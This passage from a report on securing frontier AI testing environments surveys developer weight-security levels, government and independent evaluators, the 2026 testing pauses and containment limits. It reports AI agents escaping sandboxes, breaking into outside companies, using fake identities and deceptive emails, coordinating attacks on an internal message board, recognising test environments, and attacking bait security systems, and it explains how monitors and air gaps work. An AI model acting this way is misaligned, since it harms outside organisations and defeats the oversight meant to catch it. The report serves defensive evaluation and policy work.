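| OpenAI | To write a stricter security standard in future | Risks "sufficiently minimized"; no attackers named | Slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Up to SL4, for AI that can fully automate AI research | SL2 | SL2 |
| xAI | Nothing about future security | Enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" | Claim "very implausible"; no level given |

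Google DeepMind made the most modest and most believable claim, but SL2 would probably not stop a criminal syndicate that set out to steal a particular model. In February 2025, DeepMind described its planned safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively", about a year before Anthropic made a similar change.

OpenAI's statement is harder to assess because the company did not say whom its defences should stop. In August 2025, a year before its warning about Astra, OpenAI had not yet written a security standard above its current one.

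xAI claimed a higher level of protection than even Google did, but offered no evidence for it. The same day, reports appeared that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of chatbot conversations. A company may guard its model weights very differently from its chatbot conversations, but the leak gave outsiders no reason to take the claim on trust. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure at xAI that tied release decisions to whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

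Meta, whose LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, rose from sixth to fourth place in the same index. The Institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and gave that framework a C-. None of the index's 37 indicators is devoted to weight security, so the grade cannot be converted to a RAND level.

The Institute found that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no full safety framework, so outsiders have no commitments to compare with the companies' practices. It credited Z.ai with some measures for responding to incidents and reducing risks from internal use. At Alibaba, the model developers and a separate security team share responsibility for safety. Neither description is enough to estimate how hard it would be to steal the companies' unpublished weights.

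Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, gave a broader estimate in *Security*, a talk from May 2025. Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Some of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, while others were far lower. This was a personal judgement, since no company publishes its security level, but it roughly agrees with Stein-Perlman's.

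Both estimates are more than a year old and predate Anthropic's hardening programme. Security may have improved since, but the threat has also grown. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic warned that AI capabilities were improving faster than defences, and that developers were adding computers from providers whose security varied.

### The distance to SL5

The SL5 Task Force, in an undated statement of its aims titled *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, judges that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5 and that, on the present path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has automated AI research. The Task Force exists to promote SL5, so it has an interest in making the need look urgent. But Anthropic, which has no obvious reason to understate its own security, reported that it had met its automated-research threshold in November, three months after conceding that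 it could not stop the most capable attackers.

The Task Force wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped to make this possible within three years. Some obstacles have little to do with technology. US security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its engineers are foreign citizens, and few want to move to a remote data centre. Strict limits on access to information would also slow research.

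Even if the Task Force succeeds, an upgrade that takes three to six months would come too late for an evaluator with only days or weeks to test a model. Thiergart also doubts that any facility could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, and sees strong containment as a way to gain time for better solutions.

### What outsiders cannot check

No public audit certifies that a developer has reached a particular security level, partly because there is no agreed test and partly because some secrecy is legitimate. When Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 controls in October 2024, it kept the description general to avoid helping attackers. One planned control was a set of fake model weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder touched them, which wouldn't work against a thief who knew which files were fake.

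The same secrecy can hide a weak defence. After the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that the company had not fully answered its questions, such as which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Legislators have good reason to want this information, but it could also help a thief, so a confidential briefing might be better than a public reply.

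Independent reviewers can get around this difficulty by seeing the confidential details and publishing only their conclusions. Anthropic's policy requires such a review when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the risk. At least one reviewer must read each section with almost nothing redacted, and the company asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy does not require reviewers to try to steal the model's weights.

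A practical test can find problems that a written account leaves out. In February and March 2026, a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. By August the company had fixed some of them. This test concerned monitoring, but outsiders could test a developer's protection of its model weights in the same way if the developer allowed it.

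### Models with published weights

Everything above assumes that the developer wants to keep the weights secret. Some developers publish them, and from then on no facility can contain the model, because nobody can recall the copies. A dangerous-capability evaluation can affect the decision to publish only if it takes place before publication, and until publication the weights need the same protection as any others.

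Once a model's weights are public, evaluators no longer have to guard them, and anyone with enough processors can examine and retrain the model without the developer's permission. Evaluators still need a sandbox to stop an agent from attacking outside computers. But if they discover a serious danger, they can only warn people and help them prepare.

Defenders can prepare better before a model is released than after. When Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was unusually good at cyberattacks, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software, and delayed a general release until it had stronger safeguards. A developer planning to publish weights could likewise let defenders use the model first to find and repair software flaws. This approach suits software because people can often patch it in days or weeks, but preparing for new biological weapons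 could take far longer.

Keeping a model secret also achieves less when a published model is equally capable. The blogger who reviewed Anthropic's risk report believes that Z.ai's GLM 5.3, which is available without comparable restrictions, is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, stealing Mythos 5 would give a criminal little new ability. This is the blogger's opinion, and the two models would have to be equally capable in the particular dangerous ability in question.

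Thiergart points out that developers would need strong security even if their rivals published equally good models, because an attacker may want to sabotage a model instead of stealing it. This also applies to developers who publish their weights. If someone tampers with the training data unnoticed, every downloaded copy of the model will be affected.

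## Where could a government or an outside evaluator test a dangerous model?

If a developer's own computers are not secure enough for a dangerous model, someone else needs to provide a secure place to test it. Several governments have bodies that test frontier models, and the United States also has intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories with long experience of guarding secrets. These organisations disclose their budgets and test counts more readily than the size and security of their testing facilities.

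| Body | Money and staff | Tests on record | Access to the model | Site and computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10–15 million a year; under a third of AISI's staff | More than 40 by May 2026 | Developers provide models, often with reduced safeguards; method undisclosed | Agreements allow classified testing; location and computers undisclosed |
| NSA (US) | Undisclosed for this work | Undisclosed | Voluntary, for up to 30 days; method undisclosed | Undisclosed |
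| US national laboratories | Undisclosed for this work | Some tests for nuclear risks | Some released models on government computers | Supercomputers and secure sites; share free for testing undisclosed |
| AISI (UK) | Roughly $80–90 million a year | 30 models, 2023–2025 | Early access by agreement; method varies | Priority on public supercomputers; any high-security site undisclosed |
| EU AI Office | Undisclosed for this work | Undisclosed | Legal power to demand access | Undisclosed |
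| METR, Apollo Research, Irregular | Private organisations | No common count | Often the developer's interface | Own sandboxes; weights usually stay with the developer |

### CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026, bringing the number of participating developers to five. CAISI has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for hacking skills and for help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to Johnson in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

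Experts from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security group that CAISI convenes. The taskforce gives CAISI access to specialists in nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, whom a small office could not employ itself. But NIST describes the taskforce as a group of experts and does not mention any computers or buildings that come with it.

It is unclear how much of the testing happens on classified computers. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models "will be tested in classified environments", which is firmer than NIST's own wording. CAISI had been renamed by November, and NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its mandate as leading "unclassified evaluations". Any classified room it uses therefore probably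 belongs to another agency.

CAISI's budget also makes it unlikely that it owns a large secure facility. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, gives a figure of only $10 million. The loan covered a period that ended in September, which probably explains the difference. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to grow, estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for roughly 40 people and $10 million for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computers.

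CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed one director in April after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In an emergency, somebody at CAISI would have to negotiate with a developer over a very valuable file, and an acting director with another full-time job is not well placed to do it.

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, and Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited it in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

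The halt was partial. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In July CAISI and AISI also published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both models have published weights. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) quotes the Kimi K3 assessment in a letter to the Commerce Department, and complains that even CAISI's reports on Chinese models no longer cover propaganda and censorship.

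The reported restriction applied to publication, and two sources told Transformer that CAISI's testing continued. But outsiders can no longer easily see how much testing it does, and the figure of more than 40 evaluations dates from before the restriction.

CAISI also has little say over what happens to the models it tests. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos or Fable model days before the Commerce Department used export controls to take both offline, but the test results had little influence on that decision.

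### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

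A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary and the order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence, so a developer could refuse access even to a model that alarmed the NSA.

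The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. The order requires protection for the models that the government receives, including against insiders, but it does not specify a security level. It also does not define "access", which could mean a login to the developer's servers or a full copy of the weights.

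The agencies had finished a more detailed framework by 4 August, when White House staff met companies to discuss it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework and will give the details only to participating companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes some of its contents, based on people familiar with the process and other news reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Officials from several agencies review the submitted models, which stay in "high-security environments" with detailed access logs during the review. The developer's own employees have only limited access.

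Companies are supposed to submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, but it also means the government sees a model late in development, possibly months after the first signs of danger appeared. A launch-ready model also normally has its safeguards on, so evaluators who want the helpful-only version would have to ask for it separately.

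The agencies in charge differ greatly in how much they can contribute. CISA has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. IFP notes that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. The NSA has far more relevant expertise and wants a larger role. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

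The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch mistakes. The arrangement also makes it harder to inventory suitable test sites, since the NSA is the agency most likely to have one and the least likely to describe it.

### Laboratories and classified clouds

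The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres assess models, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the government. These centres already work for the Defense Department, have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Using them may be the quickest way to add test sites, because nobody would have to build or accredit a new one from scratch. But the proposal gives no figures for their computing capacity, and defence work may already fill their secure rooms.

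The Department of Energy's national laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers and people who know how nuclear weapons work. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that the department's nuclear security agency had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already publicly available, in a top-secret environment to see whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information.

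Commercial clouds are another possibility. Amazon and Microsoft run data centres with no internet connection for American intelligence agencies, and both companies have made language models available on them. These sites have the right kind of processors and staff with security clearances. But the companies built them for agencies that want to use models for intelligence work, and those agencies might object to sharing a network with a model suspected of being dangerous.

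### Can a classified network contain a hostile agent?

All these arrangements show that a government can run a large AI model on a classified network, but not that it could contain an agent there that was trying to get out or do damage.

A classified network would help by keeping agents off the internet. In AISI's July tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the agents used fake identities on GitHub (a site where programmers share code), tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. They could not have done any of this to outsiders without an internet connection.

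An air gap around a company's network does not by itself stop AI agents from coordinating inside it. At a conference in August, two OpenAI security researchers traced the Hugging Face incident to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks. According to Nolan's summary of the talk, the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which over time became a kind of message board where they shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. The message board was on OpenAI's own systems, so cutting the company off from the internet would not have stopped the agents from using it.

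The same thing could happen on a classified network, where the neighbouring systems might hold intelligence files or weapons designs instead of a company's code. Governments designed these networks mainly to keep outsiders out and to control what each cleared user can read. Moving a dangerous test from a developer's site to a classified one could increase the harm from an escape, unless the testers separated the testbed from the rest of the network.

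Better evidence of containment would include a dedicated network with no path to other classified systems, rehearsals of an emergency shutdown, and a test in which skilled attackers tried to break out. NIST's announcement, the executive order and the reports on the unpublished framework describe none of these. The NSA may well have them, but it would have good reasons not to disclose its defences. Until someone with access confirms that these measures exist, a planner could reasonably rely on a classified site to protect weights from theft, but not to contain an agent.

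### Have the weights of an unreleased model reached a government site?

None of these public sources shows that the weights of an unreleased frontier model have been held at a government testing site. The closest evidence is three ambiguous phrases. NIST reports that developers "provide CAISI with models", some of them unreleased, but a developer could do that by giving CAISI an account on the developer's own servers. The executive order refers to "access". Nolan reports that submitted models stay in "high-security environments", without saying whether these belong to the government or the developer. The restriction on the company's own employees might suggest the developer's site, since they would otherwise use the model there every day.

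The cases from Los Alamos and the nuclear security agency show that a government can host a commercial model. But in both cases the government had time to prepare, and the published plans did not involve a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release. Moving such a model would require engineers who could make it run on unfamiliar machines, and many of them would lack a security clearance. A first attempt during an emergency would probably be slow, even at an excellent site.

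### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is much larger than CAISI. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Combined with the two different figures for CAISI's budget, both funding ratios imply that AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year.

AISI's technical record is also more visible than CAISI's. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only weak evidence that AISI is better at testing, because developers choose what to put in these documents and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former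 chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, as AISI's interim director. These links could help AISI get access to a secure government site quickly, although they don't show that it has one of its own.

AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers. The best known, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors and could easily run several copies of a frontier model. But scientists from many institutions share it, which makes it a poor place to store weights that a foreign state wants to steal. It would be more suitable for testing models with published weights, or for running the simulated networks that an agent attacks while the agent's weights stay elsewhere.

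The agents in the July incident ran without important cyber safeguards, but AISI's researchers still do not fully understand why the agents moved from the test environment to real targets. Nolan reported in August that AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests and was building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

American secrecy might also prevent Britain from helping. CAISI and AISI have an agreement to share research and testing, and their joint work on Kimi K3 shows that the agreement works for a model anyone can download. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear whether the White House framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the American models that most need a second evaluation.

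### Other governments

The European Union has legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, either through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. These powers would help if a developer refused to cooperate, but the Act does not provide a secure place for the test. If the AI Office demanded a copy of a dangerous model's weights before it had such a place, it would add to the risk.

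Japan and Singapore each have an AI safety institute. Japan's has published guidance on how to test models, and Singapore's, at Nanyang Technological University, has coordinated joint tests with other countries, including tests of AI agents. Such work makes results more comparable between countries, and most of it needs no high-security site. It shows little about whether either country could take in a stolen or uncontrollable model at short notice.

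China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began in 2025 as a network of existing universities and research organisations. Foreign evaluators can study the many Chinese models with published weights, but they find it much harder to judge where the Chinese government would test an unpublished model, or whether it would share the results.

### Independent evaluators

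METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have experienced staff and their own testing tools. Some developers have given them more access than an ordinary customer gets, as Anthropic did when METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring. But independent evaluators usually work on models that stay on the developer's servers, and RAND's SL4 benchmark would require this.

Keeping the weights with the developer protects against one danger, but the evaluator is still responsible for the sandbox. In August it emerged that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because the evaluator, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment. The model found a vulnerability in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. Irregular stressed that this was not a sandbox escape, so engineers need not look for a flaw in the sandbox software, but the harm to the other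 company was the same.

Kimi K3 caused a similar problem that month. According to Khanna's letter, the model escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet while a third party was testing it. The researcher who reported the case said the model pursued its goal by any means and lacked guardrails against escaping. Moonshot AI had already published the weights, so the testers needed only a better sandbox. Such a sandbox costs far less than a facility that protects weights, and a small organisation could realistically own one.

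To test a secret and highly capable model, independent evaluators would probably have to bring their staff and tests to someone else's secure site. If the host arranged their entry and approved their software in advance, they could start work at once. Otherwise, they might spend much of a 30-day review waiting for permission.

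## What did the testing pauses of 2026 show about spare capacity?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and the testing company Irregular each decided that some of their environments were no longer safe enough for the models running in them. These decisions were a natural experiment on spare capacity, because an organisation with a better environment ready could have moved its work there within days. Instead, the work mostly stopped and engineers rebuilt the existing environments.

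The pauses are a rough experiment, because the organisations chose when to stop and restart and spent part of the time investigating what had gone wrong. A nine-week pause therefore does not mean that a safe environment takes nine weeks to build.

| Organisation | What stopped | For how long | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models running code or using internet tools on research computers | From July; many workloads still paused on 18 August | A restricted way to run code, then one workload at a time |
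| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller runs first; the large run on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Frontier training without live internet |
| Anthropic | Cyber tests of unreleased models | Briefly in-house; several weeks at outside evaluators | Tests with stronger isolation and new rules |
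| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most training by 31 August |
| AISI | Highest-risk cyber tests | About nine weeks, to 1 October | Most evaluation work |
| Irregular | Cyber tests of the affected kind | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Live internet access in internal evaluations | From October | Undisclosed |

### OpenAI's queue

In July, OpenAI models under test escaped a sealed environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face and other companies. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Agents can do little without code and tools, so the pause affected a large part of OpenAI's research.

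OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then checked each workload before deciding whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Work on products for customers continued.

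The warning about Astra came on 7 August, while this was going on. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. Eleven days later, "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

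This queue is the clearest sign of a shortage that any of the four organisations has published. OpenAI would have had little reason to set priorities if it had had enough room in the stricter environments and enough people to move the work. The order it chose was sensible, since safety tests help to show whether the rest can resume. OpenAI did not say how many workloads were waiting or how many computers they needed. It already had the processors, but many of them lacked stronger isolation around the code, separation from other networks and wider monitoring, which engineers had to add to one workload after another.

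OpenAI delayed its largest training run longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The delay was only partly due to the environment, because OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before continuing. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI described the new standards as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the engineers' time and the value of the postponed research.

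On 20 September, 23 days after restarting the large run, OpenAI stopped again. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* records that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Two months of hardening had evidently left at least one route to the internet open. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

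### Four evaluators out of action together

AISI discovered on 28 July what its agents had been doing on the live internet. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. They needed about nine weeks to resume most evaluation work, with several AISI teams and the National Cyber Security Centre working on it. A smaller institute might well have taken longer.

The delay is more surprising because AISI already had some of what it needed. AISI says all its evaluations except the cyber tests used fine-grained network controls, which let an agent reach some addresses and not others. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Before restarting, AISI tightened the network controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design.

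AISI lost this capacity because the models had become more capable. So a count of secure testing places can go out of date the day a developer finishes a new model.

Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests in an outside evaluator's environment. The company paused its own cyber tests of unreleased models only briefly, but Reuters reports that tests by outside organisations stopped for "several weeks". One likely reason is that Anthropic could change its own sandboxes directly but had to ask every outside organisation testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular also paused its evaluations because of its misconfigured environment.

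At the end of July, all four organisations had some cyber testing on hold, and none was in a good position to take over another's work. An inventory made in June would have listed them as four separate sources of capacity, but they shared the weakness of trusting environments designed for less capable models.

AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were suspended both on 7 August, when OpenAI warned about Astra, and on 1 September, when it confirmed that the model met the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI had promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. AISI may have helped in other ways, but it could not run its most demanding cyber tests on the first model that OpenAI had placed at the Critical level.

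Some commercial capacity did exist. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that World Wide Technology, an American technology company, said customers could safely test advanced AI models at its Advanced Technology Center. The company was promoting its own service and did not say how the centre would protect the weights of an unreleased model. The centre may still be a realistic option for tests in which the weights stay with the developer.

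Reviewers were scarce too. In April, before any of these incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them. An automated review flagged problems, and a person then judged each case. During the freeze, Anthropic found faults in more than a tenth of the environments and repaired those before reinstating them. It later discovered that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In an emergency, the same people would have to check new test environments in much less time.

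### What monitoring uses up

Under OpenAI's new monitoring, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the share varies widely by type of work.

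A site with a fixed number of processors loses slightly less than 20 percent of them to monitoring. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the processors that tests use, a site with 1,000 processors can use about 833 (1,000 ÷ 1.2) for tests and needs the other 167, a sixth of the total, for monitoring.

It also needs people at all hours. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, but this is far shorter than the delay at AISI in July, when agents were active on the internet for up to three days before general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic. By November OpenAI had added a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so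 most of the remaining delay is in deciding to give the order.

Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries aggressively to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly has internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic gave no figure for the computing this takes. In cyber tests, where the agent is supposed to attack things, a monitor that cannot distinguish the practice target from a real one will keep ending valid tests. Anthropic therefore advises evaluators to give the monitor a description of what each exercise permits.

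### Replacing the internet

In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, with minimal effects. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

AISI allowed access to the live internet because it wanted agents to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Without that access, the testbed has to supply whatever the task requires. That usually includes a large, searchable collection of stored web pages and copies of the software libraries that programmers normally download. An agent may also need simulated services, such as email, a code-sharing site and the system that turns web addresses into the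 numbers computers use. Cyber tests also require networks of practice machines to attack, with accounts and passwords that work nowhere else.

One way to simulate a service is to install real software on an isolated virtual machine, which behaves convincingly but takes time to set up. The other way is to have a second language model invent the service's replies. Anthropic did this in a set of experiments, using another model to simulate the result of every action the tested model took. This method is quick and can't harm outside systems, but an invented website may contradict itself from one visit to the next, and a capable model could notice.

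Stored material also makes it easier to set an impossible task by accident. If the solution depends on a library that nobody copied, the agent cannot succeed by the intended route. In some of AISI's July runs, a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable within its limits. AISI thinks that such tasks push models towards "transgressive" solutions, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without this fault. Somebody should therefore check that each task can be solved before a dangerous model attempts it.

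Anthropic asks its outside partners for this check and for a trial attack on the sandbox. The model under test first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a good way to find faults, but it occupies the facility before the test officially begins and may require a second environment. Anthropic also wants prompts to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access. In July its models were wrongly told they had no access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

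Even Anthropic's default arrangement leaves one connection open, to the servers where the model runs. A testbed can do without any outside connection only if it holds the model's weights, and the site must then protect those weights from theft.

### What an offline test misses

Some dangerous skills are easy to measure offline. To test whether a model can attack a web browser, for example, evaluators need little more than a copy of the browser. In one such test by OpenAI, Astra had to exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs websites' code, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

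Offline tests are worse at measuring what a model can do with other people's help or carelessness. A software maintainer simulated by a language model might be easier or harder to fool than the real maintainer whom an agent at AISI tried to manipulate, and researchers cannot ethically test the difference on people who have not agreed to take part. An offline testbed also lacks whatever its builders did not think to copy, including recently disclosed flaws, so an agent that fails because a tool is missing will look less dangerous than it is.

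Models may also recognise that they are being tested. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed part of a timeline of the institute's research.

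This makes good behaviour in a simulation harder to interpret. OpenAI built a test with bait to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56 percent of runs. Astra never did, and OpenAI used the result as evidence that Astra was better aligned, shortly before releasing it. Astra may be better aligned, but a model that could tell the simulation from a real network might behave well only in the simulation, and the score alone cannot rule this out.

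Partly restoring internet access may be the best compromise for tests that depend on it. Internet access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests, but AISI now requires its staff to justify it for each evaluation. Anthropic considers access case by case, depending on whether evaluators can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

### The Australian guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November, after most of these changes. The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests of cyber capabilities. It concentrates on the riskier tests, in which agents can run code or use tools, passwords and networks, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards.

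The agency's first recommendation is threat modelling, which means working out before a test how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection it will have. AISI's experience shows the value of this, since it gave agents internet access to fetch tools and did not foresee that they would use it to approach people. The agency also recommends limiting permissions and applying the lessons of each incident to later tests.

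The guidance defines a "testing harness" broadly, to include monitoring, working procedures and supporting infrastructure as well as the software that runs the test. A government buying capacity could usefully adopt that definition, because a room full of isolated processors would not meet it. The guidance covers how to build and operate an environment, and a new evaluator could save weeks by starting from it, but it doesn't increase the number of environments that exist.

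### Can any facility hold a sufficiently capable model?

All this work would be pointless if a capable enough model could escape from anywhere. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical argument for a version of this claim. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program will finish or run for ever.

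No program can examine every other program and correctly tell whether running it would harm people. Suppose such a perfect harm-checker existed. Take any program *P*, and write a new one that runs *P* in a harmless simulation and then, if *P* finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when *P* finishes, so the harm-checker could tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved is impossible. A containment system therefore cannot rely on a perfect harm-checker to decide which programs are safe to run.

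The proof is sound, but it applies to a checker that has to be right about every program, with no limit on time or memory. A testing site has one model, on a known number of processors, for perhaps two weeks. Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular system. A computer can always find out whether a given program does a certain thing within a fixed number of steps, by running the program for that many steps.

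To contain a model, a facility does not have to predict what the model will do. A computer without any network connection cannot send an email, whatever program it runs. Engineers can establish facts about a barrier without knowing anything about what is behind it. For example, they have proved mathematically that the code of seL4, a small core for operating systems, follows its specification. Such a proof depends on assumptions about the hardware and covers only the escape routes that the engineers thought of.

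The objection still has force on that last limitation. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A barrier made of ordinary software becomes less trustworthy with each generation of models, even if nobody changes it. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that agents now require a "true air gap". Accenture sells security services, but the July incidents support Sidhu's view. An air gap leaves fewer routes out, mainly storage drives, stray signals and the people who read the model's answers. The SL5 rooms deal with the first two fairly well. Nobody has shown how long a careful team could read a very persuasive model's output without being manipulated by it.

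The time limit reduces the chance that containment fails during a test. If, for illustration, containment had a constant 0.1 percent chance of failing each day, the chance of at least one failure in *n* days would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1.4 percent for a two-week test and 31 percent for a year. Real risks would not stay constant, because an agent that remembers earlier sessions can learn about its surroundings. Evaluators can limit this learning by wiping the environment between runs. They can also switch the model off after testing, since weights on a disconnected drive can be stolen but cannot do anything by themselves.

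## Can secure enclaves replace a dedicated facility?

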